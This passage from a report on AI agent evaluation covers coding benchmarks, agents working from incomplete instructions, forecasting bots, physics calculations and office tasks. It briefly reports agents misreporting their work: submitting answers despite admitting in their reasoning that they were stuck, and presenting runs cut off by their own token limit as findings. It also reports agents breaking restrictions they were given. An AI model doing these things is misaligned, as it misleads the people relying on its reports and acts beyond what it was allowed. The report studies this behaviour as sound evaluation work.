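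OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, while others checked too little and accepted unfinished fixes. Both benchmarks take their tests from old patches, and developers wrote those tests to check one particular solution, not to grade every possible one.

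### FrontierCode and the maintainer's standards

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch without having a maintainer read each one. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version, which Cognition released in June. More than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria, which fall into several types:

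| What the maintainer wants to know | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Held-out tests; for complex tasks, an AI model adapts them to the agent's code |
| Does it break anything or violate the project's style rules? | Commands that build and check the project |
| Are the agent's own tests useful? | The tests have to fail on the original, faulty code |
| Does it change only what it needs to? | Limits on the files and the number of lines, sometimes with an AI model's assessment |
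| Is the code readable and well designed? | An AI model compares it with the maintainer's written criterion |

The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, which a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted percentage of all criteria that it meets.

In one task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was the same, so a test of the output couldn't detect the problem. But if someone later changed the function, for instance to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had specified that this problem should block a merge, so the patch failed.

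In October 2026 Cognition released a harder version. Cognition reports in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1, and that the tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and a closely related part has the same bug, the agent has to find and fix both.

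The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points on the old version to 28 on the new one. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The new version has larger tasks as well as stricter grading, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from the grading.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November and reported a score of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0. In the same comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The models ran at different effort settings, which control how much computation they use, so the differences between their scores are only approximate.

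A score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the patches cleared every blocker to merging. The share could be higher because patches that clear the blockers can still lose points for quality. If those patches scored 90% on average, about 55% of all patches would have cleared the blockers.

FrontierCode also tests part of METR's suggestion about prompting, because it gives agents the project's guidelines for testing, formatting and style. The best model still loses about half the available points. This suggests that an agent can't work out everything a maintainer wants in a particular case from general rules alone. It doesn't refute METR's suggestion, because the tasks are much harder than those in SWE-bench Verified and the agents still can't ask a maintainer for comments.

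The benchmark's standard may also differ from the one that projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the patch that the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks found mistakes in the merged code. An agent could therefore lose points for a flaw that the maintainers missed. A patch also loses no points for a flaw that no criterion covers, even if a maintainer would have objected to it.

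Using more computation did not reliably raise scores on FrontierCode. Fable 5.2 scored lower at its maximum effort setting than at the setting just below, though the drop may be due to chance. It cost an average of $44.70 per task at the maximum, compared with $6.72 at "high". A larger budget did let agents get further in MirrorCode, where they could keep comparing their work with the original program. In FrontierCode, agents have to guess what the maintainer will object to, which could explain why extra effort helped less.

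## Software tasks with missing information

METR's review studies graded the same patches in two ways. Other researchers have kept the grader the same and changed the instructions. They remove details from a software issue, let an agent work from the rest, and run the usual hidden tests on the result. In another condition, the agent can question a simulated user, an AI model that has the full description. Comparing the results shows how much the missing details reduce the agent's performance and how much of that loss it can recover by asking questions.

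### One task before and after the cut

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-INTERACT*, include a task in which an agent adds a function called parse_duration to the web browser qutebrowser. The function turns text such as "1m1s" into a number, and the full description sets out exactly what it should return. Suppose someone shortens the description to "Add a function that converts durations such as 1h1m1s into a number." An agent might then make these guesses:

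| Input | Full description | Plausible guess | Could the agent find out by looking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1m1s" | 61000, in milliseconds | 61, in seconds | Perhaps, if existing code will pass the result to a timer that counts milliseconds |
| "-1s" | −1, to signal an invalid value | An error | Only if similar functions in the project follow the same convention |
| "60.4s" | −1, because fractions are invalid | 60.4 | Probably not, since both choices are reasonable |

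Any tests the agent writes for its version will contain the same guesses, so they will pass. The hidden tests will fail because the agent's code returns 61 instead of 61000.

A real user might not mind some of these differences. Someone who had never thought about fractions might be happy with 60.4. Hidden tests enforce even the original developer's arbitrary choices, so the experiments may overstate how often a wrong guess would bother a user.

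### Measuring how much questions recover

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each issue, keeping the general problem but leaving out the details an agent would need. In the condition with questions, the prompt told agents that the user had more information and required them to ask for it, in at most three exchanges. GPT-4o also played the user.

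All six models did significantly better with questions than without, but significantly worse than with the full description. In the best case, questions raised the success rate by 74%. After asking questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 39.6% of the issues and Claude 3.5 Haiku fixed 26.8%, each about 80% of what the same model achieved with full descriptions. That share was 89% for Claude Sonnet 4, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

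These percentages sound like the share of the loss that questions recover, but they are higher than that, because an agent that asks nothing still solves some issues. If F is the success rate with the full description, S the rate with the short one and Q the rate with the short one plus questions, then:

share of the loss recovered = (Q − S) / (F − S)

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), a follow-up study, used 250 shortened issues and had one model ask questions at the start before another did the coding. The coding model, Seed OSS 36B, which has downloadable weights, solved 41.6% of issues with the full description, 22.4% with the short one, and 35.6% with the short one after GPT-5 had asked questions. GPT-5's questions brought it to 86% of its full-description rate but recovered only 69% of the loss caused by shortening. The first figure is higher because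 the model would have reached 54% of its full-description rate with no questions at all.

### Results from newer models

Two benchmarks from the company Scale AI tested newer models that both asked the questions and wrote the code. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made 100 variants of 75 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, each with one or two pieces of information deleted. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, had people build three to five gaps into each of 150 software tasks. Some gaps were missing values, and others were ambiguous or contradictory requirements. Both teams counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded, whereas *Asking What Matters* allowed one attempt.

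| Study | Model | Full description | Gaps, no questions | Gaps, questions allowed | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asking What Matters* | Seed OSS 36B, with GPT-5 asking | 41.6% | 22.4% | 35.6% | 69% |
| Pu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | All |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 16% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | None |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | None |
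| Trinh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | Near 0 | 9% | At most 14% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | Near 0 | 5% | At most 6% |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | Near 0 | 2% | At most 3% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 67% | Near 0 | 1% | At most 2% |

In the study by Pu and colleagues, the models that recovered little mostly didn't ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of its runs, Gemini 3 Pro in 12%, Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Some of the 75 tasks count more than once among the 100 variants, so GPT-5.2's score of 91% doesn't mean that starting with missing information and asking questions is better than having a full description.

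Scores on HiL-Bench were much lower, partly by design. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost always failed without asking for the missing information, and an agent has to fill every gap to pass. The models filled only 24% to 36% of the gaps.

Pu and colleagues also chose their mix of tasks. In 35 of the 100 variants, agents had reliably worked out the missing detail themselves in earlier trials. The loss in performance would have been larger with fewer such variants. Neither benchmark therefore shows how much missing information in everyday requests would lower agents' performance.

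Newer models score higher on HiL-Bench. Scale Labs' leaderboard lists Meta's Muse Wonder at 79.67 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.32. In the original study, no model completed more than 40% of tasks when it could ask questions, or scored above 58% on the quality of its questions, even on the easier database tasks that make up the other half of the benchmark.

### Noticing that something is missing

To recover a missing detail, an agent has to notice the gap and then ask a question that gets the answer.

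*Ambig-SWE* tested the first skill separately by giving agents either the full or the short issue and making questions optional. When the prompt said only to ask if something was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the short issues. When the prompt stressed that success depended on asking, it failed to ask about 18% of them, and it asked needlessly about only 3% of the full issues. Given the same emphasis, Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the full issues. Qwen3 Coder never asked under any prompt. The test counted only questions from the first three turns, so it would have missed questions from an agent that discovered a gap later.

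On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models more often proceeded on a mistaken belief without detecting that information was missing.

Some gaps are harder to notice because they don't get in the way. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, varied the instructions for 48 command-line and office-style tasks and ran five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in four scaffolds. Nobody answered the agents' questions. The three kinds of gap had different effects:

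- When the goal was unclear, agents finished the required work 57 percentage points less often than with full instructions. Some of them had stopped to ask.
- When the context was unclear, for example which of several data sources to use, agents used the most computation, about 67,000 extra tokens per run.
- When the restrictions were unclear, agents finished almost as often as before, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 points.

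An agent will probably notice when it doesn't know what to produce, but if it doesn't know that a file is off limits, it can open the file, finish the job and see nothing wrong. Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answering agents' questions by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's results under full instructions. This completed much of the unfinished work but eliminated few of the violations, because agents rarely asked questions in those cases. The test is harsh when the instructions never mention the restriction, though agents also broke restrictions that the instructions stated vaguely.

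A better scaffold can help agents handle missing information. *Ask or Assume* (2026) reports that a team of agents with a separate step for detecting gaps beat a single agent's score of 61.2% on shortened SWE-bench Verified issues and asked fewer questions about simple issues. But *CONTRA* (2026), which tested agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and other models, found that this method still often failed to ask necessary questions. *CONTRA*'s own method generates many possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change the code.

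### Asking a question that gets the answer

When an agent asks for missing information, the wording of its questions matters. In *Ambig-SWE*, Llama asked whether there were "any known workarounds", and the simulated user didn't know of any. DeepSeek asked for implementation details that someone reporting a bug would not have. Claude models more often asked what went wrong and what should happen instead.

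*Asking What Matters* found that the full issue contained the answers to only about 37% of GPT-5's questions. The paper suggests asking for things the user can see or do, such as sharing an error message or running a command. Error messages seemed to be the most valuable missing detail, probably because they point to the part of the code that failed, but the ranking was statistically uncertain.

Asking more questions did not reliably produce better results. The team trained a small model to ask fewer, more useful questions, and it asked an average of 3.0 per issue, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. With the small model's questions, the coding agent solved 36.8% of issues, about the same as with GPT-5's. When the team left the reward for answerable questions out of the training, the agent solved 24.4%, barely more than when no questions were asked.

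### What to look up and what to ask

Agents can fill many gaps without asking the user. One short issue in *Ambig-SWE* described a failure of "a method" on a certain type of input in Python 3 but didn't name the method. Claude Sonnet 4 asked the user, who named it. An agent could also have searched the code for likely methods and run each on that type of input, and a failure would have been a clear signal that it had found the right one. But running the code wouldn't show whether a user wants "60.4s" to count as a valid duration.

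In practice, METR's "information seeking" factor covers only gaps that an agent can fill without asking a user, because its tasks have no user to ask. To separate these from gaps that only a user can fill, Pu and colleagues ran agents on each task variant without a user and sorted the variants by outcome. Agents always failed on 31 variants, succeeded on some attempts at 34, and reliably succeeded on 35. This measures what those particular agents could infer. A more capable agent might find an answer in the code that these agents missed, and a success can come from a lucky guess rather than a search.

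In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 Coder got similar amounts of information from the user, but Sonnet asked four questions on average and Qwen asked six. Sonnet explored the code before asking, while Qwen asked straight away, sometimes about things it could have looked up. Even after the user told Qwen which files to change, it often searched for them again.

Inspecting the environment first also helps an agent discover what it needs to ask. On the database tasks in HiL-Bench, Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and 11% when it had only the written request. For instance, a request for "quick pit stops" may seem clear until the agent finds that the database records only durations and nothing defines "quick".

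But existing code can mislead agents. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark about building software for clients, tells agents that a program's current behavior is evidence, but not proof, of what the client wants. If every function in a project returns −1 for invalid input, the client may want a new function to do the same, or may have requested the work because that convention caused problems.

### When the user supplies everything

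Raghavendra and colleagues tested agents that eventually receive the missing information. Their simulated user starts with a brief request, inspects the agent's work and adds requirements a few at a time. They didn't test agents on the brief request alone, so their results can't show how much the conversation improves the agent's performance.

| Model | Full description at the start | Requirements revealed in conversation |
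|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The study used 75 tasks, so each figure could easily be off by several points, but the drop for the two best models is too large to be chance. The agents' failure to discover the requirements explains only part of the drop. In the failed runs, about a third of the problems were ordinary programming errors, and another third were requirements the user had stated earlier but the agent never implemented. Bad assumptions and misunderstandings made up about 14%. An agent that builds a program around the first few requirements may also have to rework it when the next one arrives, which gives it more chances to break something.

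### Whether simulated users resemble real ones

A simulated user replies immediately, however many questions the agent asks. In *Ambig-SWE*, it also had information about which files needed changing and what developers had written about the issue, so it was better informed than the person who reported the bug. The agents given the full description did not get the list of files. Some of the apparent recovery may therefore come from information that was never in the original issue.

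Agents ask fewer questions when told that the user has little time. Pu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a set of tool-use tasks. It asked 266 questions when told the user was ready to answer, and 124 when told the user was very busy. Asking raised its partial-credit score by about 26 points in the first case and 17 in the second.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 real people and found that the simulators made agents look more successful than they were. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users led to overestimates of agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimates on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved success rates by up to 9 points. Both studies used customer-service tasks, where users have less technical detail to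 explain than in software tasks, so the size of the error may differ for software.

Simulated users can also be less helpful than people. In HiL-Bench, the simulated user answers "irrelevant question" unless the agent asks about one of the planned gaps, whereas a colleague might answer a vague question with a useful hint. About 12% of the problems Raghavendra and colleagues identified arose because their simulated user never mentioned a necessary requirement.

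### Whether deleted details resemble real vagueness

In *Ambig-SWE*, researchers instructed GPT-4o to make each issue summary too abstract for a coding agent to solve. They compared these summaries with real issues that human reviewers had judged too vague, and found that the real issues more often included code snippets, error messages and steps to reproduce the problem. These details help an agent most, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much a typical vague bug report hurts an agent's performance.

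*Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) argues that formal bug reports are unlike the messages developers send to chat assistants, and that benchmarks built on these reports overestimate agents' abilities. If the chat messages are much shorter, the artificial summaries may be more like everyday requests than like the bug reports they came from.

Studies also disagree about whether leaving a detail out is worse than wording it vaguely. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" could be especially damaging, because agents confidently picked a file, while a complete omission was easier to notice. Huang and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, whether it concerned goals, context or restrictions. Huang and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because it comes from five models, while Pu and colleagues' comparison used only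 Gemini 3 Flash, though the two studies used different tasks.

Naturally vague issues avoid artificial deletions, but they have no complete version to compare against. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) keeps the original request and reconstructs the unstated requirements from the merged patch and its tests. Some of those requirements may be decisions a developer made while writing the code, in which case the user could not have answered a question about them when the work began.

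## Forecasts and physics calculations that the agent cannot check itself

In the experiments with shortened software issues, agents could run their code but didn't know exactly what the user wanted. Forecasting questions and physics calculations, by contrast, are exact and have definite answers, but the agent has little or no way to tell while working whether its answer is right. A grader can check the answer later, so both belong to Greenblatt's middle level, where only the trainer can check. If a lack of feedback during the work were enough to hold agents back, they should do badly on both.

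### Scoring a forecast

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which people and AI bots estimate the probability of future events. One question in spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. A bot could read the news and answer 10%, but it had no way to test that number. Even once the outcome is known, a single forecast is hard to judge, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

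A fair score therefore has to average over many questions and reward honest probabilities. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains why the simplest rule, a score equal to the probability given to the actual outcome, fails. Someone who thinks a die has a 17% chance of landing on six would average 0.72 by answering 17%, but 0.80 by answering 5%. Metaculus uses the logarithmic score instead:

log score = ln(p)

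Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under this rule the honest answer averages −0.45 and the exaggerated one −0.54, so honesty gives the better result. To compare bots with professionals, Metaculus takes the difference between their log scores and multiplies it by 100:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(p of the bots / p of the professionals)

One point means that the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 1% higher than the professionals did, in relative terms (for example, 50.5% instead of 50%). These invented forecasts show how the score behaves:

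| Bots' probability of Yes | Professionals' probability of Yes | Bots' score if Yes | Bots' score if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | −15 | +29 |
| 99% | 90% | +10 | −230 |

One confident mistake, as in the second row, can cancel out more than twenty confident successes.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Each season, Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their track records, with a team of the ten best bots. It picks the bots by their scores on other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions used in the comparison. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. In spring 2026, the professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

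*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led the bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, a gap of that size means the bots gave it 59.8%. In spring 2025 the gap was 20 points, which corresponds to 60% for the professionals and 49% for the bots.

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
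|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Spring 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Roughly −7 to 6, calculated from the p-value |

The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), but the professional team could still be several points better or worse than the bot team. A 20-point lead for the professionals is no longer plausible. The best individual professionals remain ahead of the bots. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in spring 2026 and all ten in spring 2025.

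Stronger models and better scaffolds probably explain the improvement. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's own simple bots, which generally search the news and then answer a fixed prompt, reached the top ten. Better feedback can't explain the improvement, because the bots had no more of it in 2026 than in 2025. The professionals even had an extra day per question.

Bots have also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026 (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). No AI had won the Cup before (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). The contest was still close in late August, when the leading bot had 661 points and the best human had 621 (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

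The Cup is a less clean test of work without feedback. Metaculus usually ranks tournament forecasters by their total score across all questions, with zero for any they skip, which favours a bot that never gets tired or busy. Forecasters can also revise their estimates as news arrives, and that news can show that an earlier estimate was wrong. The tournaments behind the comparison with professionals don't require forecasters to update their estimates.

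The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports a similar result on a separate benchmark, comparing AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that databases of sports or climate records can settle some of the questions, and that the models may be copying prices from prediction markets. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts. Its objection about copying still matters here, because a market price gives an agent an outside estimate to compare with its own, which is a form of runtime feedback.

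### Fifty unpublished physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 50 research-level problems across theoretical physics, including fluid flow, particle physics and cosmology. A world expert without AI could typically solve one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. The problems require extending known methods to new cases, but no new theory. As far as the team knows, none of the answers was public when the agents were tested.

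In one problem, the agent has to calculate a quantity, the Page time, for a black-hole model in four dimensions. To solve it, an agent would find a paper on the five-dimensional version, adapt its equations, solve them numerically and read off a number. The agents could run scripts and, in one of two conditions, search the web. They received no hints or feedback on whether their answers were right. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. A script with the wrong formula can still run and print a believable number, so the agent gets no error message to react to.

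| Agent | Correct out of 50, with web search | Correct out of 50, without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's run with web search cost $116, or about $2.33 per problem. Each agent attempted the set only once per condition, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%. The score is still a large improvement on February 2025, when *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) found that the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, could not solve most of its research-level problems. The two problem sets differ, but Chandra and colleagues judge theirs to be more advanced on average.

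The first round of marking counted several more of Astra's answers as wrong. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and their corrected answers matched Astra's. The experts had also been working without an outside check until their answers were compared with Astra's. That comparison would have missed any mistake that Astra and an expert shared. Shared mistakes are unlikely with numbers this hard to guess, but some experts had used AI tools on their solutions, which makes both shared mistakes and leaked answers somewhat more likely.

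With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which no agent solved. It asked for a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution fits the question's wording only loosely. An agent could test a candidate equation by solving it and comparing the result with the curve, so imprecise wording explains this failure better than missing feedback does.

### Exact questions and short tasks

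The forecasting and physics questions are both exact, so they show how agents perform when instructions are clear but runtime feedback is weak. The best agents do well under these conditions. The physics results are stronger evidence of this because the scores are absolute, and an agent that gets 98% right has almost nothing left to gain from feedback. Metaculus compares bots with professionals who can't check their forecasts either. A tie suggests that the lack of feedback hurts bots no more than it hurts professionals, but both might forecast much better with feedback.

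Weaker agents have more to gain from feedback. Chandra and colleagues believe that even the weakest agents in their study could become substantially more accurate if a physicist examined their output and asked for refinements. They did not test this, and neither study gave the same agent the same questions with and without feedback.

Both kinds of task are also short. A forecast is a single judgement, and a day's calculation has few places for an early mistake to spread. TheoPhysEval includes one set of linked problems, on the electronic structure of materials, where mistakes can spread further. With web search, GLM made a sign error near the start and carried it through the set, which is largely why it scored lower than it did without web search. A software project that takes months has far more steps that depend on earlier ones, so success on short calculations is not good evidence that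 an agent could finish such a project without tests.

The physics problems also begin after someone has turned a broad question into a specific calculation. Chandra and colleagues report, from experience rather than measurements, that current agents are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first is too hard, and that they tend to propose new problems that physicists find dull.

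### What may replace outside feedback

Training on questions with known answers, comparing several attempts, and cross-checking within a single attempt could make up for the missing feedback, but the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

A model that has practised on thousands of settled questions may have learned which kinds of reasoning tend to work, even if it gets no feedback on the current one. Lightning Rod, an AI company, offers a small forecasting model that it can train for a customer's field. Such practice could plausibly explain the leading general models' results too, but neither Metaculus nor Chandra and colleagues tested this. The physics results do show that training supplied a lot of knowledge. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature, yet most agents did nearly as well without the web, so the models had apparently memorized the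 formulas.

Bot makers' use of past questions is better documented. In a survey after the spring 2025 season, Metaculus found that good practice included reading a bot's reasoning on old questions and improving its prompts and scaffold for the next ones. Many winning bots also adjust their probabilities after forecasting and avoid extreme values, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. If events that a bot rated at 90% have happened only 80% of the time, its maker can use that feedback to lower the bot's future 90% forecasts.

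This works only when outcomes eventually become known. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the open challenges. One example is forecasting how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, that forecast has no outcome to score or learn from.

Repeated attempts are standard in forecasting. Metaculus's own bots generally forecast each question five times and submit a combined figure. The winner of the spring 2025 tournament combined five forecasts from three or more models. If each forecast is typically off by 10 percentage points and the errors are independent, the average of five is off by about 4.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by 7.7 points, and more attempts could not bring it below 7.1. Attempts by the same model probably share many errors because they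 draw on the same training and often the same news.

Combining different bots gave mixed results. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, a difference that could be noise. Larger teams did worse. Wilson reports that in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weak forecasters lowered the score far more than averaging could raise it. TheoPhysEval graded one run per problem, so its scores don't depend on outside voting between runs.

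Cross-checks within an attempt are the hardest to observe. The fixed prompt for Metaculus's own bots requires them to describe how the event could happen and how it could fail to happen before they give a number. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models at two levels of reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher level. GPT-5.1, for example, rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points against the other bots in the comparison. If effort made no difference, the probability of all eight improving would be 0.4%, though the comparisons were not fully independent because they used the same questions. A year earlier, extra reasoning had made o3's forecasts worse. It is unclear from the scores whether the models used the additional effort to check their forecasts or to consider more evidence.

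In physics, an agent can create some runtime feedback. It can derive a formula, then check it against a numerical calculation of the same quantity or a simple case with a known answer. But the derivation and the check may contain the same mistake, as can happen when an agent writes tests for its own code. A program that checks proofs, by contrast, would catch any faulty step in the reasoning.

Chandra and colleagues did not count how often agents made such checks, but the most accurate agent, Astra, wrote the least. With web search, it wrote about 18,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 143,000 for Opus 5.5 and about 460,000 for DeepSeek, so its lead did not come from producing more reasoning or more checks.

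## Freelance and office work graded by people

The client who orders an animated advertisement decides whether it is good enough, and an agent working alone learns that decision only after finishing the work. Unlike a physics problem, the advertisement has no single right answer, and unlike a forecast, it can't be checked against an eventual outcome.

People grade agents' work in both the Epoch Automation Reports, which use tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects. The tasks in both benchmarks are also long and complicated, which could lower agents' scores however the work was graded. A third benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, helps separate the effect of human grading from that of long, complicated tasks, because it uses programs to grade long professional tasks.

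### Tasks from Epoch AI's own office

The Automation Reports grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own tasks to AI agents. The agents failed all of the tasks. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the idea to six models and 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of new research.

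According to Epoch AI, each agent got about as much context as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt and no human help. An agent could look at a chart it had made, but it couldn't ask a colleague whether the chart was good.

People graded the results against the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. The score is the share of criteria that the work meets, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

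That doesn't put them two-thirds of the way to automating the work, because some criteria are much easier to meet than others. For example, agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it.

The leading models did best on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Models with downloadable weights struggled even with the well-defined tasks. These results are consistent with the feedback explanation, but there were only 11 tasks, about two for each of the five areas, and the open-ended ones also required a sense of what Epoch's readers find useful.

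Feedback doesn't help if the agent misreads it. For example, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A careful researcher would have suspected the limit, but Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

In a design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a chart crammed with information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple one.

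Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing the task keeps the benchmark focused on what agents can't yet do, but the results therefore understate how much of Epoch's work agents can handle. If Epoch drops each task once agents master it, the number of tasks done to standard will stay near zero even as agents improve.

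### Claude Fable 5.2 pulls ahead in November

The next round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again tested six models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center.

An agent can average 82% and still rarely complete a task to standard. If a rubric has 20 criteria and the agent has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. With a 95% chance per criterion, it would meet them all 36% of the time. Agents could therefore improve for a long time without completing any task to standard, and then start completing several in quick succession.

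The 17-point gap is surprising because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI gives Fable 5.2 a score of 174. The October leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, tied on office tasks even though Astra was three points ahead on the index. One possible reason for these mismatches is that benchmarks often cover only work that is easy to grade, as Hong and colleagues point out, so they may miss differences in judgement.

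The size of the gap is uncertain because there are only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The true gap could then be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points.

Other tests rank the two models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but rates it poorly at software engineering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". Hong's results contradict this claim for Epoch's tasks, but Epoch is a single employer and may be stricter than most.

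Hong also noted several weaknesses that held models back on research tasks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

That preference could help explain why they kept their first attempts. An agent with no outside feedback can still improve its work by writing several drafts and choosing the best, but only if it can tell which is best. If it overrates what it has already written, it has little reason to revise.

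### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, contains 240 projects that professionals had completed, mostly as freelancers. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, animations, music and small games. For each project, the team kept the original brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

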